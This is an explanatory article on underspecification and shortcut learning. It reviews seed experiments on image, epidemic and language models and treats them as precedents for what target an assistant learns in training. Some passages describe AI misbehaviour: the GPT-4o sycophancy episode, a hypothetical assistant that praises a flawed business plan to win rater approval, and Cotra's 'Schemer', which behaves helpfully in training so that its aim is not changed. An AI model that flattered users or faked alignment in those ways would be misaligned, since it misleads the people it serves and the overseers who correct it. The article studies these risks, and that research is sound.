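# Underspecification and shortcut learning as precedents for which values a trained model acquires

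## The question and the ideas it needs

Underspecification and shortcut learning are closely related problems in machine learning. Models that get the same score on a test can rely on different features of their input and then behave differently when the input changes. Most of the evidence comes from programs that sort images or sentences into categories. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what their designers intend, have treated it as a precedent for a harder question. During training, an AI assistant earns reward for answers that are good, that please whoever rates them, and that sound like a helpful assistant. Usually one answer does all three, and the question is which of them the assistant learns to aim at.

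### What a test score covers

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train an image classifier, developers show it labelled pictures, compare its output with the right label, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this millions of times. Nobody writes down the rule the model ends up applying, and usually nobody knows what it is.

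A model could do well on its training pictures just by memorizing them. Developers therefore set some of the data aside at random and use it only for testing. A good score on this held-out data shows that the model has learned something that works on pictures it has never seen. But because the split is random, those pictures come from the same cameras and places as the training pictures, and reflect the same habits of whoever collected them. Statisticians say that both sets come from the same distribution. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compare the test result to a contract that covers only the model's average performance on future data from the training distribution.

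*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example of a simple network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. The network could therefore tell the two apart by at least three features: shape, the number of white pixels, or position. Held-out pictures followed the same pattern, so using any of the three could give a perfect score on them. When the researchers broke the link between position and category, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had been using position. Nothing in the training data favoured shape over position, although people looking at the pictures expect shape to be what counts.

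Breaking that link is an example of distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it later receives. Someone who learned to drive in a dry country faces a distribution shift when they move somewhere with icy winters.

In the toy case, position was a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the right answer in training but that the designers did not intend the model to use. In the standard example, most photographs of cows show them on grass, so a classifier can do well by detecting grass, but it then fails on a cow standing on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues recount a more worrying case, in which a model detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was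 more common at some hospitals than others.

The random seed is the number that sets the random parts of a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. When several rules fit the training data, the seed can affect which one the model learns. Similarly, two students who study the same flashcards in different orders may both pass the exam using different memory tricks. Developers usually choose the seed arbitrarily, but D'Amour and Heller (2021) point out in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* that it can affect how the finished model behaves in a new setting.

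Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. A toddler who learns the word "cup" from a red plastic cup will usually apply it to a white china cup but not to a red plastic spoon. Without some inductive bias, a learner could not generalize beyond its examples. Geirhos and colleagues trace this bias in neural networks to four ingredients: the architecture, the training data, the formula that measures error, and the method for adjusting the weights. Changing just one of these can change which solution a network learns. For example, a convolutional network, which detects the same patterns everywhere in an image, could not have learned the position shortcut in the stars and moons example.

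### Three things an assistant could be aiming at

An AI assistant starts out as a language model trained to predict the next word in a large collection of documents. Post-training then uses fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to turn this predictor into something that answers questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe, which goes back to OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022. Developers first fine-tune the model on well-written example answers. They then collect judgments about which of several replies is better and use them to train a reward model, which predicts which reply a rater would prefer. Finally, the assistant writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers also reward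 correctness directly. Lambert calls the reward signal in the standard recipe "at best a proxy objective", meaning a stand-in for what the developers care about.

Developers try to make the reward signal a good stand-in for what they want. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company considers when it chooses reward signals: whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes post-training as a way to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a document called Claude's constitution. It also mentions crowd workers who help by selecting the responses they prefer. Values, raters' preferences and an assistant character are therefore all part of the same training process, and its designers try to keep them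 consistent with one another.

Each of them is a candidate for the model's target, meaning what its behaviour is in effect aimed at after training. The word does not imply that the model has wishes. The evidence for a model's target is what the model does when candidate aims conflict. A model whose target is goodness does what is in fact right and helpful, one whose target is rater approval does what the rater will score highly, and one whose target is the assistant persona does what the assistant character would do.

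Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a language model learns from its training documents to simulate a huge range of characters, or personas, both real and fictional, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, rewarding a reply makes the Assistant more like a character who would have given it. They say they are unsure how complete this account is. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) also raises doubts about how reliably a model stays in character.

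Suppose a user asks for comments on a plan to sell fresh soup to supermarkets. If the plan is sound, a helpful assistant would say so and suggest some small improvements, and the rater will like that reply. Now suppose the supermarkets pay after ninety days but the suppliers want their money after thirty, so the company runs out of cash in its fifth month even though it makes a profit on every carton. The model can spot this problem, but the rater, who has a few minutes and no training in accounts, cannot and will take a blunt warning for needless pessimism.

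| Target | Sound plan | Plan with a fatal flaw that the rater cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Goodness | Says that the plan is sound and suggests small improvements | Warns that the cash will run out, and accepts a lower score |
| Rater approval | Says that the plan is sound and suggests small improvements | Praises the plan and suggests small improvements |
| Assistant persona | Says that the plan is sound and suggests small improvements | Depends on the character: a frank adviser gives the warning, while a polite and cautious one adds a general line about watching cash flow |

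The sound plan is ambiguous data, a training example on which the candidate targets lead to the same response. A model could see a million sound plans and earn full reward on all of them whichever target it had. The flawed plan clearly distinguishes goodness from rater approval. It distinguishes goodness from the persona less decisively, because a model with a frank enough persona would respond just as a good model would. Telling those two apart requires a case where the right thing to do is out of character.

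If flawed plans appear often in training and raters keep missing the flaws, the reward favours a model that aims at approval over one that aims at goodness. D'Amour and colleagues call this kind of problem a structural failure. They distinguish it from underspecification, in which the intended solution scores as well as its rivals but training may still produce one of the rivals.

OpenAI had a problem close to the structural kind in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Evaluations before launch generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like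 it, but a few expert testers said it felt slightly off. The company launched anyway and began to withdraw the update three days later. The episode is good evidence that users of a real product can approve of behavior that isn't good without the usual tests catching it, but it is poor evidence about ambiguous data because the reward itself had changed.

### Where the comparison came from

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) extended the argument from classifiers to goals before today's assistants existed. It deals with trained models that themselves search for actions serving some internal objective. A dataset often contains too little information to pin down one concept, so many ways of classifying do well in training besides the one the programmers had in mind, and the paper argues that the same is true of objectives. A cleaning robot whose internal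 objective is to sweep dusty floors as often as possible cleans well in training but, given the chance later, scatters the dust so it can sweep again. A robot whose objective is to collect dust in its vacuum cleaner does equally well until it finds a potted plant and vacuums up the soil. The paper concludes that most models that do well in training will have the wrong objective, because many wrong objectives fit and only one right one does. That inference is shakier than the examples, because it assumes that training is about equally likely to produce each objective that fits, and a learner with an inductive bias favors some over others.

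Ajeya Cotra's essay *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, published on the blog Cold Takes in September 2021, presents the version that reached a wider audience. It asks the reader to imagine objects called "thneebs", all red and all the same shape, and then to decide which of two new objects is a thneeb. One has the right shape but a different colour, and the other is red but the wrong shape. Most people go by shape. Cotra writes that a neural network would probably go by colour, because colour is easier to learn in training, for reasons not well understood. (Experiments on texture and shape in photographs complicate this claim.) Once a model recognizes redness perfectly, it makes no errors on the training images, so there is little left to push it towards shape. The programmers may be disappointed, but Cotra argues that the result contains no "logically-deducible error",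 because the network started from different assumptions and the programmers cannot prove that theirs are correct.

The essay uses a story to move from features to motives. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, without references and using only tests a child can devise. The applicants include Saints, who want to help; Sycophants, who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term; and Schemers, who want the job for their own purposes. All three kinds can pass the interview, and Cotra offers the story as an imperfect analogy for training, which also selects on outward behaviour.

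The Saint corresponds to goodness and the Sycophant to rater approval. Cotra's essay has no counterpart to the assistant persona, which is unsurprising because it was written more than a year before ChatGPT. The Schemer is more extreme than any of the three targets in the table. In Cotra's example, a model in training to design drugs comes to aim at understanding physics and chemistry, because early on this nearly always led to better drugs. Once it knows enough to recognize that it is in training, it acts as helpfully as it can so that further training does not change its aim. A colour-based classifier does nothing to protect what it has learned from further training, and it fails the first time someone shows it a blue thneeb.

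### The argument from precedent

Put as premises, with the targets in the place of shape and colour, the argument runs:

1. Several targets fit the training data. For most prompts in post-training, the reply that is good also pleases the rater and suits the assistant character. This is false wherever raters reward mistakes that they cannot see.
2. The training score cannot choose between those targets. Models with different targets would earn about the same reward, and would do so on held-out prompts of the same kind too.
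3. Something else does the choosing. It might be the inductive bias of the network, the habits left over from pretraining, or the random seed. If it is mostly the seed, the outcome is a lottery. A regular bias would be better news, since developers could learn to predict it and perhaps to steer it.
4. The choice shows only when conditions change, on inputs where the targets recommend different responses. Developers can write such inputs in advance, but they have to think of the right cases and know the right answers, and the soup plan is a case where the rater does not.

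If all four hold, high reward and good held-out results are weak evidence about what a model is aimed at, but the model isn't necessarily aimed at something bad. According to Cotra, optimists expect the Saint to be the easy solution for training to find, as redness is for the network, while pessimists expect it to be the unnatural one, like shape. The thneeb example doesn't settle this disagreement, because a preference for colour over shape isn't evidence about whether honesty is easier to learn than flattery.

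The premises also assume that a model's behaviour follows some pattern when the candidate targets conflict. Some of the optimists in Cotra's essay doubt that advanced models will have long-term goals at all, and think that describing them as Saints and Schemers makes them sound too human. Defining a target by behaviour avoids part of this objection, because the argument then requires only that pattern and no inner motive. But a model might warn about the cash in one flawed plan and praise the next, depending on how the user phrased the request. There would then be no answer to the question of which target that model acquired.

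## Equal test scores, different models

Researchers can use classifiers and small language models to test two premises of the argument from precedent directly. One is that models that behave differently can all score well, and the other is that something besides the score then determines which of them training produces. Researchers train the same model many times, changing only the random seed, check that the copies score alike, and then look for inputs on which they behave differently. The results support both premises, though less evenly than one would expect from the best-known numbers.

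### The near-optimal set

D'Amour and colleagues, a large team mostly from Google, put the problem in the notation of statistical learning. A pipeline is everything that goes into a training run, including the data, the architecture and the method for adjusting the weights. It picks a predictor f from the set F of functions that the architecture can express. A loss function ℓ scores each prediction against the true label, and the average loss over the training distribution P is the predictor's risk:

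R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P

A held-out test estimates a predictor's risk. The near-optimal set, F*, contains the predictors whose risk is about as low as the pipeline can get. The pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different members of F*.

That alone is harmless, because two networks can have entirely different weights and still give the same output on every input they will ever receive. It becomes a problem when members of F* differ on inputs from outside P, because a developer who looks only at risk has no reason to prefer the one that behaves well on those inputs.

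The tolerance implied by "about as low" also matters. If models with slightly lower risk behaved much better elsewhere, the tolerance would be too loose, and a stricter developer could find the right model by its test score. D'Amour and colleagues therefore check, where they have enough runs, whether small differences in test score predict behaviour on the new inputs. These differences usually predict it weakly or not at all.

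In a structural failure, the intended predictor isn't in F*. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin lesion classifier that relied on ink marks. Doctors had drawn the marks around lesions they already thought cancerous, perhaps because of things the photograph didn't show, so a model that ignored the ink would have had lower test accuracy. But there will be no ink when the model is helping to make the diagnosis.

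When a model relies on a shortcut because of underspecification, removing the shortcut should not lower its test score, and the paper has one preliminary example. Networks that predicted acute kidney injury from hospital records relied, to varying degrees, on the time of day, which partly reflects the ward's routine. When the team removed the timestamps and retrained the networks, the test score stayed the same.

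### An epidemic with two futures

The cleanest illustration in the paper involves no neural network. The standard textbook model of an epidemic divides a population of N people into the susceptible (S), the infected (I) and the recovered (R):

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − I/D

dR/dt = I/D

Here β is the number of people an infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible, and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. A forecaster has to estimate both from early case counts.

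At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the second equation becomes dI/dt = (β − 1/D)I. Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts can determine only that difference, not β or D separately. The rate is 0.2 a day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 (0.3 − 0.1) and when β = 0.7 and D = 2 (0.7 − 0.5). In a city of a million people with ten cases, both versions predict that cases will double about every three and a half days and reach roughly 550 after twenty days.

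The later course depends on the product βD, the number of people whom each early case goes on to infect. It is 3 in the first version and 1.4 in the second. Infections peak when new cases just balance recoveries, which happens when the susceptible share S/N has fallen to 1/(βD). Dividing the second equation by the first gives dI/dS = −1 + N/(βDS), and integrating that from the start of the epidemic to the peak gives the largest share of the population infected at one time:

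peak share = 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD)

If βD = 3, about 30% of the city's population, or 300,000 people, would be infected at the same time. If βD = 1.4, it would be about 4.5%, or 45,000 people. The forecaster's data fit both values equally well, so they can't tell the city which outcome to prepare for.

A fitting program will still return one answer. It starts from a guess and adjusts β and D until the error is close to zero. Every pair with the right difference meets that condition, so the program stops at the first one it reaches. D'Amour and colleagues simulated this and found that changing only the initial guess for D produced a wide range of forecasts, some with peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. Their simulated data came from these same equations, so a wrong model of the disease can't explain the variation. Epidemiologists solve this problem by using other kinds of evidence,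 such as measurements of how long patients carry the virus, to determine D.

The same thing happens with real data in genetic risk scores, which predict a trait from a weighted sum of genetic variants. Neighbouring variants tend to occur together, so a researcher can swap one for another with little effect on accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues made such swaps at random to build 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye. The scores were about equally accurate for people from the mainly British population that supplied the training data. Their accuracy varied far more for other people in the same database, and a score's rank in the first group barely predicted its rank in the second (the rank correlation was 0.135, where 1 is perfect agreement).

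### Retraining with a new seed

Nobody can write down F* for a deep network as a curve of β against D, so D'Amour and colleagues sample from it by training the same pipeline repeatedly with small arbitrary changes, mostly to the random seed. They confirm that the models have nearly the same held-out score, then give them a stress test, an evaluation on inputs chosen to reveal what a model relies on. If the results vary between models, the pipeline does not determine that aspect of their behaviour. The method can only underestimate the problem, because changing the seed reaches only part of F*.

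Their largest image experiment used ResNet-50, a standard classifier, and ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Fifty models trained identically except for the random seed averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ImageNet test, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. The team then tested the models on heavily corrupted digital versions of the same photographs. Pixelation cut average accuracy to about 20% and raised the standard deviation to 2.4 points, more than twenty times the original spread. Changes in brightness cut average accuracy to 61%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Models that did well on one kind of corruption showed little tendency to do well on another.

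On ObjectNet, a set of photographs that show familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, pairs of runs gave different answers for 51% of images. The figure was about 25% on the part of ImageNet that matches ObjectNet's categories, which is a fairer comparison than the 16% on all of ImageNet because ObjectNet covers fewer categories. Low accuracy also left more room for disagreement on ObjectNet, since the runs were right only 26% of the time and two runs can be wrong in different ways. Their overall accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, though a statistical test found that this was more variation than chance would produce.

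More training data raised accuracy without removing the spread between models. The team took a larger network, pretrained on a much bigger image collection, and fine-tuned it thirty times from the same starting point. The resulting models averaged 86.2% on ImageNet and 52% on ObjectNet. On images with altered contrast, the standard deviation of their accuracy was 1.9 points, more than double that of the smaller network.

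In medicine, this spread could affect patients. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and tested them on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data. Accuracy varied more across the copies on these pictures than on the ordinary test. Two copies gave risk estimates that were almost equally reliable for the four familiar cameras but clearly differed in reliability for the fifth. Only 287 images came from the new camera, but a sample that small would not easily explain the increase in spread (p = 0.007).

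The language experiment comes closest to a question of values. It used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that developers commonly fine-tune for particular tasks. The team pretrained BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each result twenty times, which gave 100 predictors of how similar two sentences are in meaning. On the ordinary test, each predictor's scores correlated with human judgments at between 0.87 and 0.90.

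The stress test compared "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking", and repeated this for many other occupations. A predictor that ignores gender stereotypes should score the two gendered sentences as equally similar to the first. The researchers correlated the difference between the two scores with the actual share of women in each occupation, and the result ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across predictors. Predictors that relied more on gender were hardly more accurate on the ordinary test. A developer could therefore have had an equally accurate model that relied much less on the stereotype, but would have needed to look for one.

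### Sentences made from the same words

The best-known seed experiment came a year earlier, when McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned one pretrained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another (*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, 2019). Only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small final classifier changed between runs. On held-out examples from MNLI, the dataset used for training, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93% of the examples.

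In MNLI, as in most such datasets, a sentence that shares all its words with another usually follows from it. A model can therefore do well by checking mostly for shared words rather than for who did what to whom. A stress test called HANS contains sentence pairs for which that shortcut gives the wrong answer. The table shows how often the 100 runs correctly labeled the second sentence as not following from the first. Guessing would score 50%.

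| First sentence | Second sentence | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author. | The athletes saw the author. | 0% | 3% | 0% |

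People usually quote the first row, where subject and object change places. One run got every such pair wrong, while another with the same MNLI score got two thirds of them right. A reader with a basic grasp of English would score close to 100%, so even the best seeds produced models that relied less on the shortcut but hadn't properly learned the grammar.

In the third row, by contrast, the first sentence was in the passive voice, and all 100 runs failed almost every time. HANS also includes passive sentences where the conclusion does follow, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors". Every run scored at least 99% on these. Whatever the seed, the model classified the conclusion as following in nearly all the passive examples.

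D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with their five separate pretraining runs of a larger BERT. Scores on the main MNLI test stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%, but scores on HANS again varied widely and could barely be predicted from a model's MNLI score. The HANS scores also depended on which pretraining run a model came from, as McCoy and colleagues had guessed.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) examines where in the network the original 100 runs differ. Brown and colleagues took the ten best and ten worst runs on the shared-word sentences and joined the early layers of one run to the later layers of another. Joining two good runs, or two bad ones, barely reduced accuracy on MNLI. Joining a good run to a bad one also barely reduced it if the join came early, but reduced it substantially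 if the join fell in the last quarter of the network. The runs therefore seem to process sentences in much the same way for most of the network and to differ near the end. The comparison needed no HANS sentences, but Brown and colleagues had used HANS scores to sort the runs and did not try to sort them without those scores.

### Two rules that agree in training

MNLI consists of ordinary sentences, and nobody knows exactly how often its examples favour the shortcut. Artificial grammars let researchers control this more tightly. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small language models from scratch to turn statements into questions. Given "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the model should produce "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" Two rules give this answer. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb (a helper such as "does")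 to the front. The hierarchical rule, which English uses, moves the auxiliary of the main clause.

Every question in the training data fits both rules, so the data are ambiguous in the same way as the sound business plans an assistant might see. The rules produce different questions from a statement such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" A model that follows either rule scores 100% on held-out questions like those in training, but on a test made up of statements like this one, a model that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100% and one that follows the linear rule scores 0%.

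The models also had a second, easier task, which was to copy statements unchanged. Copying doesn't call for either rule, so Qin and colleagues could vary those statements freely while keeping the questions ambiguous. What decided the outcome was whether the copied statements included center embeddings, in which a clause interrupts the main sentence, as "who doesn't sing" does above. Without them, none of 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule. When all the copied statements had them, most seeds did. (Why a clause in one task should affect a rule in another belongs with the wider question of why networks prefer some features.)

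Training on a mixture of the two kinds of statement made the result depend on the seed. Qin and colleagues tested each model every 2,000 training steps and measured how much its score on the separating questions varied. In some runs the score settled, always at either 0% or 100%. In others it kept swinging, even though the score on familiar questions stayed perfect. It may not be useful to ask which rule one of these unstable models has learned, because the answer depends on when the developer stops training.

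The variety of sentence structures mattered as well as the mix. When the copied statements had fewer than five different structures, the models were stable but applied the hierarchical rule only to structures they had seen and could not extend it to new ones. With 5 to 20 structures, training became unstable. With 50 or more, the runs reliably settled on a rule, which was the linear one when simple statements dominated the mix.

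Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, repeated the question task with 80 seeds per setting and varied the size of the model. When a tenth of the copied statements encouraged the hierarchical rule, the runs split into one group scoring near 0% and another scoring between 80% and 100%. Raising the proportion moved more runs into the upper group, but some still followed the linear rule even when all the copied statements encouraged the hierarchical one. Zhao and colleagues suggest this may be due to too little variety in the data.

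Increasing model size made each model more consistent but increased the differences between models. When 90% of statements favoured the hierarchical rule, models with three layers clustered around 70%, and none applied either rule consistently. Most models with six layers reached 100%, while some went to 0%.

An experiment on a larger model also produced two clusters, but for a somewhat different reason. Zhao and colleagues made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights. They replaced part of each copy's final layers with random numbers, then trained it further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. With 5% exam questions, most copies scored close to zero because they didn't give answers in the required format. With 10%, only some had learned the format. Nearly all learned it above 20%, or at 10% when the model was three times the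 size. One cluster was better at the task, and more exam questions or a larger model removed the split. In the grammar experiment, both groups had learned a complete solution to the training questions, and the larger models were the ones that split.

### Scatter and shared mistakes

These experiments show two patterns that discussions of underspecification often conflate. Sometimes the runs generalize very differently from one another, as they do when subject and object are swapped in HANS. In other cases they all generalize in the same unintended way, as they do on the passive sentences or in the grammar experiment without center embeddings. The ordinary test misses both failures, but they need different explanations and remedies.

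Variation in behaviour between seeds is good evidence of underspecification. If two seeds produce models with the same test score, but one behaves well and the other badly, then the score did not determine that behaviour, and a model can behave well without scoring worse. A developer can therefore train several models and keep the one that does best on a stress test. This works only if the stress test covers the behaviour that matters, and D'Amour and colleagues found that results on different language stress tests were mostly weakly related.

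Agreement between runs is harder to interpret. It may reflect a structural failure, or both rules may score equally well and the network's inductive bias may lead every run to the same one. The question task is a clear case of inductive bias, since both rules get every training question right and the same architecture can learn the hierarchical rule when the copied statements change. Whether this counts as underspecification depends on the reading of the definition, because both rules get the same score but the training procedure as a whole evidently produces only one of them. Whether the cause is a structural failure or inductive bias, another seed won't help, and the developer has to change the data, the architecture or the training method.

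D'Amour and colleagues suggest that identically trained models should share the same defects if the problem is structural, and should differ if the problem is underspecification. The second prediction holds up well. But a shared defect doesn't show that the problem is structural, because runs can share a defect that no structural conflict forced on them. A seed experiment that finds no variation between runs therefore can't rule out the existence of a model that scores as well and behaves better.

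If ten assistants trained from different seeds all praised the soup company's plan, their agreement would be equally consistent with reliable training, a reward that favours praise, or a bias in the network towards learning to please. The agreement would still be useful, because a researcher could study the behaviour in one model and expect the next to behave the same way.

### How much of the spread is noise

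Some of the variation between runs is luck, because a test set is a sample and two equally good models can score differently on it. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, measured how much of the variation comes from this. In the main experiment, Jordan trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, 60,000 times at each of four training lengths. Even after the longest training, some random seeds produced test scores more than a percentage point higher than others.

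Jordan split the test set in half and found that seeds that did well on one half had almost no advantage on the other. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the second. Mistakes on different images were also close to independent. For one pair of images, 36.2% of runs got the first right and 60.7% got the second. If the two were unrelated, 21.97% of runs should get both right, and 21.83% did.

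Independent mistakes alone would give the models' scores on this test set a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed figure was 0.149. Subtracting one variance from the other (0.149² − 0.145²) leaves about 0.0012, and the square root of that is roughly 0.03. The models' true accuracy on new pictures of the same kind therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.03 points, so picking the seed with the best test score improves accuracy on such pictures by almost nothing. Jordan found nearly the same standard deviation for ImageNet.

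This result supports claims about underspecification by confirming that fully trained copies perform equally well on the training distribution, as the definition of F* requires. It also gives a reason to distrust any seed effect that rests on a small test, which is why the retinal result needed its statistical check. But sampling luck cannot produce a range from 0% to 66%, because even on a test of a few hundred sentence pairs it would typically shift a score by only about three points.

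Jordan also names two exceptions, one of which is distribution shift. On ImageNet-Sketch, which replaces photographs with drawings, the true standard deviation was 0.257 points, against 0.034 on ordinary ImageNet. That variation is real, and similar in size to the 0.2 points that D'Amour and colleagues found on ObjectNet, but it is small enough that a user would be unlikely to notice it. The larger differences between seeds come from narrower tests that isolate one kind of corruption or one sentence pattern, so less is lost in averaging. Whether seeds matter much for a given system thus depends on whether its users will meet many such cases together.

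The other exception is unstable training. Fine-tuning the large version of BERT on a small paraphrase task gave a true standard deviation of 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the base version. Some seed effects in the larger model might therefore come from failed training runs. McCoy and colleagues used the base version, and all 100 of their runs trained successfully, so failed runs don't explain their result.

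### Larger models and earlier seeds

If models all approached the same solution as they grew and trained on more data, the random seed would matter less. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, tested this on Pythia, a family of language models for which researchers have released several training runs with different seeds. At each position in a text, they compared the probabilities p and q that two runs gave to every possible next word. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(w) log(p(w)/q(w)) over all words w, which is zero when p and q match and grows as they differ.

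The runs start alike because an untrained model treats all words as about equally likely. They become more alike as they learn which words are common. From about step 256 to step 2,000, they grow less alike as they begin to use a word's context, even though each run keeps getting better at prediction. After that, runs of the larger models slowly become more alike again, and this happens faster in larger models. Runs of the smallest models don't, and they end up about as different as they were at the start.

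This is the best evidence against the simple claim that scale makes seeds matter more. The evidence is limited because the largest model in the study had 410 million weights, a tiny fraction of the size of a current assistant. The runs also converged unevenly. They grew closer on common words and on grammatical words such as "the", but on rare words they finished further apart than before training.

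More importantly, the comparison used the kind of text the models had trained on, where Jordan's results would lead us to expect agreement anyway. The six-layer grammar models agreed perfectly on familiar questions but followed opposite rules on unfamiliar ones. Models that converge on ordinary text could still split in this way, and nobody has run the grammar test across many seeds of a large commercial model.

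*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) found that differences between pretraining runs can stay hidden until later training. Yang and Park pretrained 278 small models that differed only in seed. The training data consisted of statements about 5,175 real cities, such as the distance between two of them, with a code in place of each city's name and no coordinates. To do well, a model had to learn something like a map. All the runs finished with pretraining losses within a 5% band.

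Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model on a new task, finding the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. In each training example the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and the test mixed them. Accuracy on the mixed cases ranged from 7% to 50%. Most runs failed, and only 15 of the 278 got above 30%. Pretraining loss was little help in finding those 15, since only two of them were among the 27 runs with the lowest loss. Runs that failed on the mixed cases also often scored as well on familiar cases as runs that did better on the mixed ones.

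The difference came from the models' internal maps. When Yang and Park trained a poor model to match a good one's internal activity, its accuracy on mixed cases rose to about 28%. Training it to match the good model's outputs instead left that accuracy at about 7%, although the two models' predictions became more alike. Matching internal activity also helped on a different task, in Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million weights. The city task is artificial, and failing to work out an angle is a lack of ability more than a choice between two aims, so the result applies only loosely to assistants.

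Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of their pretrained models with fourteen different seeds each, and whether a fine-tuned model was good or bad depended mostly on which pretrained model it came from. Pretraining a large model is expensive, so a developer will usually do it once and can afford to repeat only the later stages. A seed experiment limited to those stages would have shown little of the spread that Yang and Park found.

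## Why networks settle on one feature, and how they are moved off it

A new random seed often changes how a model generalizes, but all 100 copies made the same mistake on the passive sentences in HANS, so training must favour some features over others for reasons that don't depend on the seed. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties of a feature. Its predictivity is how reliably it indicates the right label in the training data, and its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input and use it. If a closed road has both a red barrier and a printed notice, a driver could rely on either, but most will react to the barrier because it is easier to notice.

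### A large feature and a small one

Size is the simplest kind of availability. Suppose each label y is either +1 or −1, and each input is the pair (3y, y). Either number is enough to give the label, but the first is three times as large. A linear classifier multiplies the two numbers by weights w₁ and w₂, adds the results, and outputs the sign of the total. Many pairs of weights classify every example correctly. For example, the classifier uses only the large feature if the weights are (1/3, 0), and only the small one if they are (0, 1).

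Gradient descent, the standard way to adjust weights, changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. If both weights start at zero, w₁ therefore always grows three times as fast as w₂. When the total for a positive example reaches 1, the weights are w = (0.3, 0.1), because 3 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 1. These are also the smallest weights, measured by w₁² + w₂², that give every training example a total with the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1. This solution is called the minimum-norm separator of margin 1.

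The two features conflict on the input (−3, 1). The total is −3 × 0.3 + 0.1 = −0.8, so the classifier outputs −1, matching the sign of the large feature. That feature has nine times the influence of the small one because it is three times as large and has three times the weight. A classifier with weights (0, 1) would output +1 here, and it does just as well on familiar examples.

Adding one counterexample to the training data, (−3, 1) with the label +1, would change the minimum-norm separator to (0, 1), which gives the large feature no weight. Gradient descent eventually approaches that solution, but it may at first favor the large feature. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) studies a similar linear model in which the shortcut agrees with the label only a fraction α of the time. If β_s is the size of the shortcut and β_c the size of the intended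 feature, the shortcut dominates when β_s(2α − 1) > β_c. The two sides of this inequality are proportional to the average first updates to the two weights. With sizes of 3 and 1, the shortcut dominates if it agrees with the label more than two thirds of the time.

### Simple features and complex ones

A feature can also be more available because it is simpler. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. Simplicity bias is their term for the tendency of standard training to find simple models.

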